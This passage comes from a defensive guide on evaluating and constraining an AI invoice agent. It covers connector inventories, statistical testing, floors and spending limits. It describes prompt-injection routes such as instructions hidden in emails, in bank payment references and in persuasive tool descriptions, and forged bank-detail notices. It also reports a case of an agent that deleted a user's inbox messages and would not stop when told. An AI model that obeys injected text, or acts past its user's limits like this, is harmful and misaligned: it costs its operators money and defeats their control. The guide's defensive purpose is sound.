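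### What each connector can send back

When an agent uses a tool, the model reads the tool's output, and the agencies warn that this output can contain arbitrary instructions. The company should therefore find out who can write text that reaches the model through each source.

| Source | What the model may read | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Emails and attachments, including text too small or pale for people to notice | Anyone who knows the address |
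| Supplier records | Names, addresses and notes | Staff, other software, and suppliers if they can edit their own entries |
| Bank feed | References on incoming payments | Anyone who sends the company money |
| Connector | Descriptions of its functions and error messages | The connector's publisher |

The payer usually writes the reference on a payment, so a stranger could send the company one cent with a short instruction in the reference, and the bank would pass it on unchanged through the bank feed. This risk is easy to overlook because the bank itself is trustworthy.

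Tool descriptions can also influence an agent, which reads them to decide which tool to use. The agencies say agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. If two connectors can both look up a supplier, the agent may prefer one only because it is described as "the most reliable source of current bank details".

The company can block some of these routes. The bank connector could pass on only dates and amounts, without the free text. An accounting connector could reject a supplier name 2,000 characters long. This won't work for the mailbox, because the agent has to read the invoices, and no filter reliably separates every hostile sentence from ordinary business text. The company should assume that an attacker's words will reach the model through the mailbox, and decide what the agent may do afterwards on that basis.

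### Cutting off access

In August 2025 hundreds of companies had to cut off the same supplier, Salesloft, at short notice. Salesloft, which makes sales software, owned Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. Many customers had linked Drift to Salesforce, the service that held their customer records. Attackers stole the access tokens for these links from Salesloft and used them to automatically copy data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports Google's findings that the theft lasted from 8 August until at least 18 August and did not involve any flaw in Salesforce's platform. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes a Google analyst who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

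Customers learned about the theft in stages. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked them to renew the connection between Drift and Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. Krebs on Security notes that Salesloft did not mention in the announcement that tokens had already been stolen. Google warned of the thefts on 26 August. Two days later it confirmed that the attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration, according to Field Effect. The attackers had used some of those tokens on 9 August to enter a small number of Google mailboxes. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* advises customers to replace every credential for every application connected to Drift.

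A customer with a perfect inventory could still have lost data, because the tokens were valid and the attackers used them before Salesloft warned customers. But on 20 August that customer could have looked up every connection it had made to Drift and revoked them all, including the email access that Google confirmed only eight days later.

A token that could move money would have been far more dangerous. The attackers had about eight working days between their first known theft and Salesloft's announcement. The invoice company pays out about $4.6 million in that time (8 × $570,000). The company should not let a small vendor store a token that can release payments unless something outside the vendor's control, such as a limit at the bank, restricts what a thief could do with it.

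The company should practise revoking access before it has to. An employee could cancel the mailbox token on the email service's own page, send a test invoice, and check that the agent can no longer read it. Cancelling the token only in the vendor's product is a weaker test, because the vendor's controls may not work if attackers have taken over its servers. The exercise should also show who can revoke access at a weekend and how long revoking it takes.

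The agencies recommend replacing long-lived credentials with ones that expire when the job is complete. A token that lasts an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year, unless the thief has also stolen the means of renewing it. But neither expiry nor quick revocation would recover payments that the thief had already released.

### Tracing what the agent did

After cutting off access, the company needs to find out what has already happened. The agent's own log may not be enough, because tools can act outside the part of the system it covers. The company also needs the accounting system's record of each change and the bank's record of each payment. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase the record of what it did.

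A company can test whether these records can be linked by picking a payment proposal at random and using the logs to find the invoice behind it, the connector and its version, the supplier record the agent read, and the employee who approved the payment. It can then start from an email and look for everything the agent did because of it. After discovering a forged notice, the company would need this second search to find every payment the forgery had affected. Many logs make the second search difficult because they list actions by time and don't record what prompted them.

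### Entry through ordinary business software

Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed on 26 October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. It was taking part in Anthropic's programme for outsiders who look for security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, personnel and IT, so they did not depend on an AI connector. Cathedral's draft report states that they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

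Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, some of which held contact details and basic account records for customers and partners. It said that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights, and that Cathedral had first tried for days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had ended the access the same day. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws.

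Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the intrusion's consequences for national security and of not disclosing everything it did, while Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum. Both companies have commercial reasons for their versions, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic had filed to go public only hours before the disclosure. Neither has named the software suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult the intrusion was. Several security researchers described it as a basic failure in third-party software rather than a sophisticated AI attack, according to Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic*.

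A buyer can learn from the case without settling the dispute, because both sides agree that the attack came through ordinary business software at a company whose own software had held up. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found significant problems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). He also thought that managing outside software is hard everywhere, but that Anthropic could have done it better. The invoice company should therefore also check other software that can reach the same mailbox or supplier records, even if it has nothing to do with AI. A criminal could redirect payments through an old expenses tool that can edit account numbers.

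凤凰网 reports that Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. The invoice company should work out whether it could do the same. Processing about 190 invoices a day by hand, at five minutes each, takes roughly 16 hours, or a full working day for two employees. If the company has already moved those employees to other work, it will be under pressure to switch a doubtful connector back on too soon. A supplier's word that it has fixed a flaw is weaker evidence than a test. A security specialist quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* argues that someone independent should verify that the attack routes are closed.

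### Where the company's control ends

A company can't test or repair everything on its list. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems of several agents by how much governance the agents share. They range from systems where one organisation controls every agent, to systems where several organisations work under agreed rules, to agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. As control becomes more dispersed, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the available safeguards itself.

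This could affect the invoice company sooner than it expects if a supplier starts using its own agent to send invoices and answer questions about them. The two agents may then exchange emails that no person reads. The company can limit what its own agent does with those emails, but it cannot inspect the supplier's agent or revoke its credentials. The inventory should therefore record whether the company can switch each item off itself, must ask the vendor to do so, or can only stop accepting what the item sends.

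### The invoice agent's inventory

Suppose the company works through the five steps before the trial and finds the following.

| Item | Who publishes or runs it | Access found | Access needed to read invoices and propose payments | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox connector | The vendor | Read, send and delete in every finance mailbox | Read one invoice mailbox | The company |
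| Accounting connector | An independent developer, with automatic updates | Read and edit all records | Read orders and supplier records; add proposals to a queue | The company |
| Bank connector | The bank | None, because it is not switched on | None | The company |
| Text-recognition service | The vendor's subcontractor | A copy of every scanned invoice | The same, with a date for deletion | The vendor |
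| Hosted model | The laboratory | The text of invoices and of whatever the connectors return | The same, without unrelated emails | The vendor |
| Token storage | The vendor, on a cloud provider's computers | The mailbox and accounting tokens | Narrower tokens that expire sooner | The company, by revoking the tokens |

Some of these findings need no further investigation. The company can replace the mailbox token with a read-only token limited to the invoice mailbox, so the agent can no longer delete complaints or write to suppliers. The accounting connector is more of a problem, because the company does not know the developer and the software can change without notice.

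An unanswered question in the inventory should block a permission only if the worst plausible answer would make that permission unacceptable. For example, the company does not yet know where the vendor would store bank credentials. This doesn't matter while the agent only reads invoices, but it has to block permission to release money, because in the worst case a thief could empty the account.

| Unanswered question | Permission it blocks | What the company can do meanwhile |
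|---|---|---|
| Who receives copies of the invoices, and when do they delete them? | Reading real invoices | Use invented invoices |
| Does access stop when the company revokes the mailbox token? | Reading the live mailbox | Upload selected invoices by hand |
| Who writes the accounting connector, and can the company hold it at an approved version? | Any live connection to the accounting system | Give the agent a daily export of orders |
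| Can the accounting login add proposals without being able to edit supplier records? | Writing proposals into the accounting system | Have the agent list its proposals in a separate file |
| Can the company trace a payment to the email that prompted it, and an email to every resulting payment? | Releasing money | Let employees release payments |
| Where would the vendor store bank credentials, and how fast could the bank cancel them? | Releasing money | Keep the bank connector off |
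| Who can prompt a change of bank details, and who confirms it outside email? | Changing bank details | Have an employee phone the supplier on a number already on file |

The workarounds have drawbacks. A daily export soon goes out of date, so the agent may miss an order that an employee entered an hour ago, and uploading invoices by hand uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. These drawbacks give the company and the vendor a reason to answer the questions, but the corresponding permissions should stay off until they do.

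The agent's named owner should date and sign the inventory and update it whenever someone adds a connector, expands a login's permissions or learns of a new subcontractor. The inventory will not show every change, because the laboratory can alter the hosted model while every connector and credential stays the same.

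## Testing the system where it will work

The inventory shows what the invoice agent can reach, but not how well it handles this company's invoices. To find out, the company has to run the agent on its own invoices and compare the results with answers it knows are right. American hospitals are a well-documented example of how much this testing can matter. Hundreds of them installed a vendor's model for predicting sepsis, and hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

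### A sepsis model that did worse than its figures

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score was high. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

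In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on 38,455 past stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They mainly measured how often the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, where guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers measured 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of its alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

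Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted Epic's analysis but disagreed with its definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Under that definition, a model can score well by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one government agencies use, and excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had intervened.

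Published results for the same model at other hospitals ranged from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

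Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. It was trained using a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

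| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a patient with sepsis scores higher than one without | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, and Epic's own figures for it, 83% to 86%, were close to what the researchers found. But a hospital still could not have copied another's settings. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, because it needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60%. That 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, since Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores at that stage. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so at that threshold the model caught only about 42% of the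 total (60% of the remaining 70%).

Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Local testing has become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Healthcare Dive reports that 82% checked the accuracy of at least some of their models in 2024. Hospitals reported these figures themselves in a survey, so they are weak evidence of how good the tests were. The figures also concern models that predict outcomes, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* found that hospitals now use tools that generate text more widely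 than predictive ones.

### Choosing the cases

The invoice company needs two sets of test cases. The first is a random sample of past invoices, which it can use to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. An employee could number last year's 48,000 invoices and let a spreadsheet pick 300. That sample may contain no forged notices or failed connections, so the second set should contain cases chosen because a failure would be likely or serious. The company should report the two sets separately, since combining them would make the error rate look higher than it is in daily work.

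Hsu and colleagues recommend that the chosen cases include difficult but permitted work, requests near or outside the agent's scope, unclear instructions, broken tools and hostile material. For invoices, the full range might look like this.

| Kind of case | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A typed invoice that matches an order | Extract the right details and propose the payment |
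| Rare | A credit note, or the same invoice sent twice under different numbers | Reduce the payment, or flag the duplicate |
| Ambiguous | An invoice that could match either of two orders | Ask an employee |
| Out of scope | A handwritten bill | Pass it to an employee |
| Broken tool | The list of orders arrives empty or a week old | Stop and report the problem |
| Hostile | A forged notice of new bank details | Leave the record alone and alert an employee |

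The accounts staff are the best source of awkward cases, because they remember which suppliers caused trouble. They should write down the right response to each case before the agent sees it. For ambiguous invoices, two employees could answer separately. If they disagree, the right response is probably for the agent to ask. The vendor should not see the cases in advance, because it could adjust the product to fit them.

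Sales demonstrations rarely include broken tools, so they are easy to overlook. The tester can simulate one by cancelling a test login halfway through a job or supplying an empty list of orders. An agent that then proposes a payment without finding an order has failed, even if the amount happens to be right.

The test must also give the agent a chance to fail, so the agent needs the same permission the company is considering giving it. The company can safely grant that permission in a copy of the accounting system, with invented suppliers and no link to the bank. If the agent tries something forbidden and a control blocks it, the tester should record both the attempt and the block, because the control worked but the agent can't be trusted without it.

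Such a copy will differ from the real system. Hsu and colleagues want each result to include a statement of how closely the test matched the deployment's tools, data, permissions and response times, and a list of any known differences. The company should also record the exact versions and settings so it can repeat the test after an update.

### Replay and parallel running

In a replay, the agent works through old cases as they looked on the day they arrived. This is fast, and the company already knows what it eventually paid. But a careless replay can repeat Epic's mistake. If the accounting data already contain the amount that a clerk entered, the agent could copy that amount without reading the invoice and get a perfect score. The tester has to remove everything that staff added after the case arrived. The amount finally settled, after any refunds and disputes, is a better answer key than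 the clerk's entry, because clerks make mistakes too.

Replay can't show everything. If the agent asks a supplier a question about an old invoice, nobody will answer. And the company's records mark a past payment as fraudulent only if someone noticed the fraud.

Parallel running comes closer to real work. The agent receives each new invoice at the same time as the staff and records what it would do, but nobody acts on its answer. Medical researchers call this silent deployment. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after surgery, suggests using it to check whether data arrive in time, whether the software runs reliably, how many alerts staff would receive and how accurate the live predictions are. For the invoice company, a few months in parallel would include month-end rushes, new suppliers and perhaps pages smudged by a faulty scanner.

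The staff should give their own answers before they see the agent's. An employee at the invoice company who sees the agent's figure first may accept it, and the tester would then count the agent's mistake as a correct answer. Wong and colleagues faced a similar problem because Epic's new version was already sending alerts during their study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so the alerts could have made the model's predictions look more accurate than they were. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions with the alerts turned off, but the hospitals depended on them.

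A computer can compare the agent's answers with the employees' and list the disagreements for someone to investigate. The tester should also check a sample of the matching answers, because the agent and the employee may have made the same mistake, such as paying a duplicate.

### Setting floors before the test

A floor is a minimum result that the agent must achieve regardless of its average. Suppose the company runs 1,000 cases, including 20 forged notices. An agent that falls for all 20 and gets everything else right scores 98%, but it fails if there is a floor for forged notices.

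The company should set its floors before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manager who has already promised to cut costs may see a score of 96% and set the floor at 95% so that the system passes. Hsu and colleagues also recommend setting floors in advance, and under their scheme, failing any one floor blocks approval. Their floors for an example agent that reviews financial crime alerts include inventing no facts in its written accounts and making no attempt to contact a customer.

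The invoice company might choose these.

| Test | Floor | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random typed invoices | At most 3 with a wrong supplier, amount or due date | It may not propose payments |
| 40 out-of-scope documents | At most 1 that it handles itself | Employees sort the documents first |
| 30 cases with a broken tool | No proposal without a matching order | It may not propose payments |
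| 60 forged notices of new bank details | No changes to a supplier's record | It may not edit supplier records |

The first floor allows some errors because a stricter one would often reject a good agent. An agent that gets 0.5% of invoices wrong has only a 22% chance of getting all 300 right (0.995³⁰⁰), but a 93% chance of making three errors or fewer. An agent that gets 3% wrong would pass only about 2% of the time. The company has good reason to tolerate no failures on forgeries, because accepting even one costs so much.

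Bank regulators in the United States take a similar approach to older kinds of models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, states that banks generally validate a model, including one they bought, before first using it, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new, so a bank that buys an invoice agent has to adapt these principles itself.

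### What a test without errors proves

Suppose the agent handles 300 random invoices without an error. Its true error rate could be zero, but it could also be higher, and the agent may have been lucky. If the agent gets a share p of invoices wrong, its chance of getting one right is 1 − p, and its chance of getting n right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect result would be a 5% fluke:

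(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 trials, it is about 1%. The next table applies the formula to the company's 4,000 invoices a month and its average payment of $3,000.

| Trials without an error | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Wrong payments a month at that rate | Value of those payments |
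|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 233 | $700,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 40 | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 12 | $36,000 |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 3 | $9,000 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 | $3,000 |

A perfect score on 300 invoices is therefore compatible with as many as 40 wrong payments a month. To lower that upper limit to one a month, the company needs about 12,000 trials without an error, or three months of invoices. These limits are cautious, so the real number of errors may be much lower. The last column also overstates the loss if most errors are overpayments that suppliers return.

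The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen at most one time in 20. The chance that this agent's rate is below 1% also depends on what the company knew about the agent beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

If the agent makes errors in the test, the upper bound rises quickly. With two errors in 300 invoices, the observed rate is 0.67%, or about 27 invoices a month. But an agent with a true error rate of about 2.1% would still have a 5% chance of making two errors or fewer, so the upper bound is about 84 invoices a month. The company should not dismiss either error as a one-off without finding the cause.

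#### Long runs and repeated cases

An agent with a high success rate on single tasks may still be unlikely to get through a day's work without an error. If it gets 98% of invoices right, it has a 36% chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.98⁵⁰) and about a 2% chance of getting all of a day's 190 invoices right.

An agent may also respond differently to the same invoice on different days, so the tester should run some cases several times. Suppose two agents each handle 100 invoices ten times and get 98% of the 1,000 runs right. One fails on the same two invoices every time, so the company can find out what those invoices have in common and send similar ones to an employee. The other fails once on each of 20 invoices, which gives the company no obvious group to exclude. Hsu and colleagues suggest extra runs where results vary or mistakes would be costly, but don't say how many are enough. It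 makes sense to count a forged-notice case as failed if any run fails, because a fraudster can send the notice again.

### When the formula is misleading

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 invoices use only ten layouts, and the agent either reads a layout correctly every time or never does. The company has then run ten trials, not 300, and the upper bound is 26% of layouts. Running 30 invoices ten times each has the same weakness. A random sample from the whole year helps, but the company should still count how many suppliers and layouts it includes.

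It also assumes that future invoices resemble the tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability varies considerably between users, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. The sepsis model's varying results are an example. If the invoice company buys a business in Germany, its earlier test will provide little evidence about how the system handles the German suppliers' invoices.

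The person or program that grades the answers can miss errors too. If the grader notices only half of the agent's errors, 300 apparently clean trials bound the true error rate at about 2% instead of 1%. If the grader never compares account numbers, the test puts no bound on account-number errors. The company can check the grader by slipping in 50 answers it knows are wrong and counting how many the grader finds. Using a second AI model as the grader saves time, but that model may misread the same smudged figure.

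Retesting until the agent passes also invalidates the result. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of processing 300 invoices without an error. If the company tests ten settings with that error rate and reports only the best, the chance of at least one clean result rises to 40%. If the vendor fixes a fault after a failed test, the company needs new cases, because the fix may work only for the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can also introduce a new fault, so earlier trials no longer count in full.

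The formula does not apply to attackers, because they don't choose their emails at random. If the agent resists 60 forged emails, the company learns only that it resists those and probably others like them. The company can learn more by giving a skilled tester a week to fool the agent and recording how long the tester takes. Even if the tester fails, a more patient or better informed attacker might succeed.

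### Failure rates too low to test

To show with 95% confidence that the agent makes no more than one wrong payment in a given period, the company needs to test it on about three times that period's invoices without an error. For one wrong payment in ten years, that would be 1.44 million invoices, or 30 years' worth.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

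The two NASA researchers also rejected two shortcuts. One is to keep fixing faults and predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. They applied this to a real program and calculated that it would need 23 fixes, and that the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Measuring how often this happens in a highly reliable system would take as long as testing the whole system. A company that uses a second AI model to check the first can't just multiply their error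 rates, because the models' failures may not be independent either.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. The invoice agent is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because it could probably replay 12,000 invoices within days. But checking the answers at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one employee's time.

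Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion for an observer who knows only that a system has worked without failure for a time t₀. Under their assumptions, the chance that it works without failure for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After three months without a failure, the chance of another three is therefore 50%, and the chance of another twelve is 20%.

Evidence from before the test can improve these odds, but usually not by much. If all n of a developer's earlier products succeeded, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the two satisfied customers in the invoice vendor's folder, that gives 75%. Good test results would raise the figure. But to conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours without failing, someone would have to believe almost as much before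 the test.

Prior evidence is more useful when the design is simple. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making small changes to proven designs and putting the functions that matter most for safety in separate, simple parts. Designers can also avoid needing such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that didn't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so any system that had to be more reliable than that needed separate protection.

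Measurement is still useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Reading invoices is a good task to measure, because the company has thousands of examples and can tolerate an occasional error. Measurement is poorly suited to fraud resistance, where an attacker chooses the examples the system will face.

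### The invoice agent's results

Suppose the company runs its test and repeats each of the 130 chosen cases five times. The agent gets two of the 300 random invoices wrong. It passes on all 40 out-of-scope documents and stops whenever a tool breaks. But it changes the supplier's bank details in response to three of the 60 forged notices. It falls for two of those three only on later runs, so the first run alone would have revealed just one.

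If the company counts a case as failed when any run fails, the agent handled 425 of the 430 cases correctly, or 98.8%. It still falls below the required minimum for forged notices, so the company should not let it edit supplier records.

The agent meets the other minimum requirements, so the results support letting it propose payments for employees to approve once the company settles the open questions in its inventory. Given two errors in 300, up to 84 proposals a month could be wrong, so employees will need enough time to find them.

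Both errors came from invoices that use a comma as the decimal mark. The company could send all such invoices to an employee. The agent made no errors on the rest of the sample, but that result isn't an unbiased test because the company chose the exclusion after seeing the errors. It needs a fresh random sample of the invoices the agent would still handle. Checking another 300 at five minutes each would take 25 hours.

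## Limiting authority and adding controls when evidence is thin

The invoice agent's test left large gaps. Up to 84 of its proposals a month could be wrong, it accepted three of 60 forged notices, and the company still does not know who writes its accounting connector. More testing would narrow some of these gaps, but it takes time and can never rule out very rare failures. In the meantime, the company can limit the agent to authority whose misuse it could tolerate. American bank regulators suggest a similar approach for models that a bank must use before validating them.

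### Matching the control to the gap

When evidence about an agent is missing, a control (a measure that prevents, limits, detects or reverses a harmful action) is most useful if it would still work should the agent prove unreliable. For example, if the company does not know how often the agent misreads amounts, a payment limit at the bank is more useful than telling the agent to be careful, because the limit does not depend on the agent reading amounts correctly.

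| What the company does not know | Control | Why it works anyway | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the agent makes mistakes | Limits on the size and total of payments; drafts for an employee to approve | The limits cap the loss at any error rate | Large invoices still take staff time |
| How well the agent resists hostile emails | No permission to edit records or write to strangers; payments only to approved accounts | A deceived agent can do little harm | Staff make those changes themselves |
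| What a connector does, and who can change it | A daily export in place of live access; a separate login; an isolated computer | A bad connector reaches only what the company gave it | The data may be a day old |
| What the agent did, and why | Only actions that the company can undo from its own records | Recovery does not depend on the agent's log | No automatic payments |

A control for one gap may not address another. A $500 payment limit would not stop the agent from sending the supplier list to a stranger. Read-only access would not stop it either if the agent can open web pages, because it could put the data in an address it visits. To prevent that, the company has to isolate the agent by blocking all outgoing connections except the few it needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such isolation as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new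 capability.

Separate credentials can also keep hostile text away from powerful permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. In the invoice case, one agent could read the emails and fill in fields for the supplier number, invoice number, amount and due date. A second program, which never sees the emails, could prepare the payment from those fields. A field that accepts only a number would keep out an attacker's written instructions but not a false amount, so the company would still need to compare the amount with the order.

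### Limits that hold when the vendor is wrong

An instruction to an agent is the weakest kind of limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A setting in the vendor's software is stronger, but the company has to trust that the vendor built it properly and that no update will break it. A limit in the company's own accounting system or at its bank works even if all the vendor's claims about the agent are false.

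| Limit | Enforced by the vendor's product | Enforced by the buyer's own systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | A "read-only mode" setting | A login that has no permission to write |
| Payment size | A rule to ask before paying $500 or more | The bank rejects larger payments from the agent's login |
| Recipients | An instruction to pay only existing suppliers | The bank pays only accounts on a list the agent cannot edit |
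| Approval | A confirmation window in the product | A second person must log in at the bank |
| Stopping | A pause button | An employee revokes the agent's logins |

To check the right-hand column, the company can imagine that a fraudster has taken over the agent completely. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends much the same assumption in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The agency says that no product can fully remove the risk of prompt injection, and that the impact can be as bad as giving an attacker direct access to the system's tools. It therefore advises designers to concentrate on safeguards that limit what the system can do and don't depend on a language model.

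Vendors offer useful controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. These controls may prevent many mistakes, but a company using the agent should leave them out when it calculates the worst case, because it cannot verify them the way it can verify limits it sets itself.

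Limits that rely on a second AI model need particular care. Yan built a system in which a model labels each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and then applies the user's rules. When Yan simulated rules that banned a category, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. The rate might be lower in ordinary use, because the test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, but it might be higher if someone tried to mislead the system with false descriptions, which the test did not include. Yan concluded that the system was not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The World Economic Forum similarly advises organisations not to rely solely on AI-based oversight for any critical limit.

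The buyer's own limits can fail too, for example if the bank applies a limit to each payment when the company thought it applied to each day. An employee should log in as the agent, try to pay $501, and confirm that the bank refuses. If the bank offers no suitable limits, the company can open a separate account without an overdraft, transfer a fixed sum into it each morning, and give the agent access to that account only, so the agent can't spend more than the balance.

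### Calculating the largest loss

Suppose the company wants the agent to pay small invoices automatically. The company limits these payments to known suppliers, invoices under $500, and a total of $20,000 a day. Staff find any error and stop the payments within three working days.

Largest direct loss = daily limit × days until payments stop = $20,000 × 3 = $60,000

The agent's error rate does not appear in the calculation, and the result holds even if every payment is wrong. Without the limits, three days of payments would come to about $1.7 million. But the bound depends on several conditions:

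- The daily limit covers every route by which the agent can pay, including any second account or company card.
- The agent cannot change the limits, the list of suppliers or their account numbers.
- The three days run from the first wrong payment until payments stop. If a fourth day's payments go out first, the largest loss is $80,000.
- An employee who finds one unexplained error stops all automatic payments, not just those to that supplier.
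- Staff check in a way that would reveal the error.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A daily comparison of payments with invoices and orders would miss a false account number. If it went undetected for two months, the bound on losses would be $840,000 (42 working days × $20,000). "Known suppliers" must therefore mean account numbers that an employee has confirmed by phone, because a forged notice could get around a restriction based only on names.

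The calculation also covers only money paid out, so it leaves out late fees, staff time spent on repairs, leaked data, and any harm to a supplier who goes unpaid.

The $500 limit is still useful, although it does not affect the bound either. A thief would need at least 40 payments to take $20,000, and staff are more likely to notice 40 unusual payments than one. The limit also reduces the loss from a fault that goes unnoticed for a long time. If a false account number got onto the list, two months of payments to a supplier who sends ten invoices a month would total less than $10,000, compared with the $60,000 calculated earlier for average invoices.

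The bound is a worst case, and the likely loss is much smaller. Suppose a third of the company's invoices are under $500 and average $250. The agent would pay about 1,300 of them a month, and at a 1% error rate it would get 13 wrong, worth about $3,300. The company needs the bound in case the 1% estimate is far too low.

Under the same assumptions, staff would no longer review those 1,300 invoices, which would save about 110 hours a month at five minutes each. They would still handle the other 2,700 invoices, which account for about 97% of the money. The company therefore gives up most of the automation it hoped for, but it can recover some by finding errors sooner. If staff checked every payment within one working day, the company could raise the daily limit to $60,000 without increasing the largest loss.

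### Delays and tested reversal

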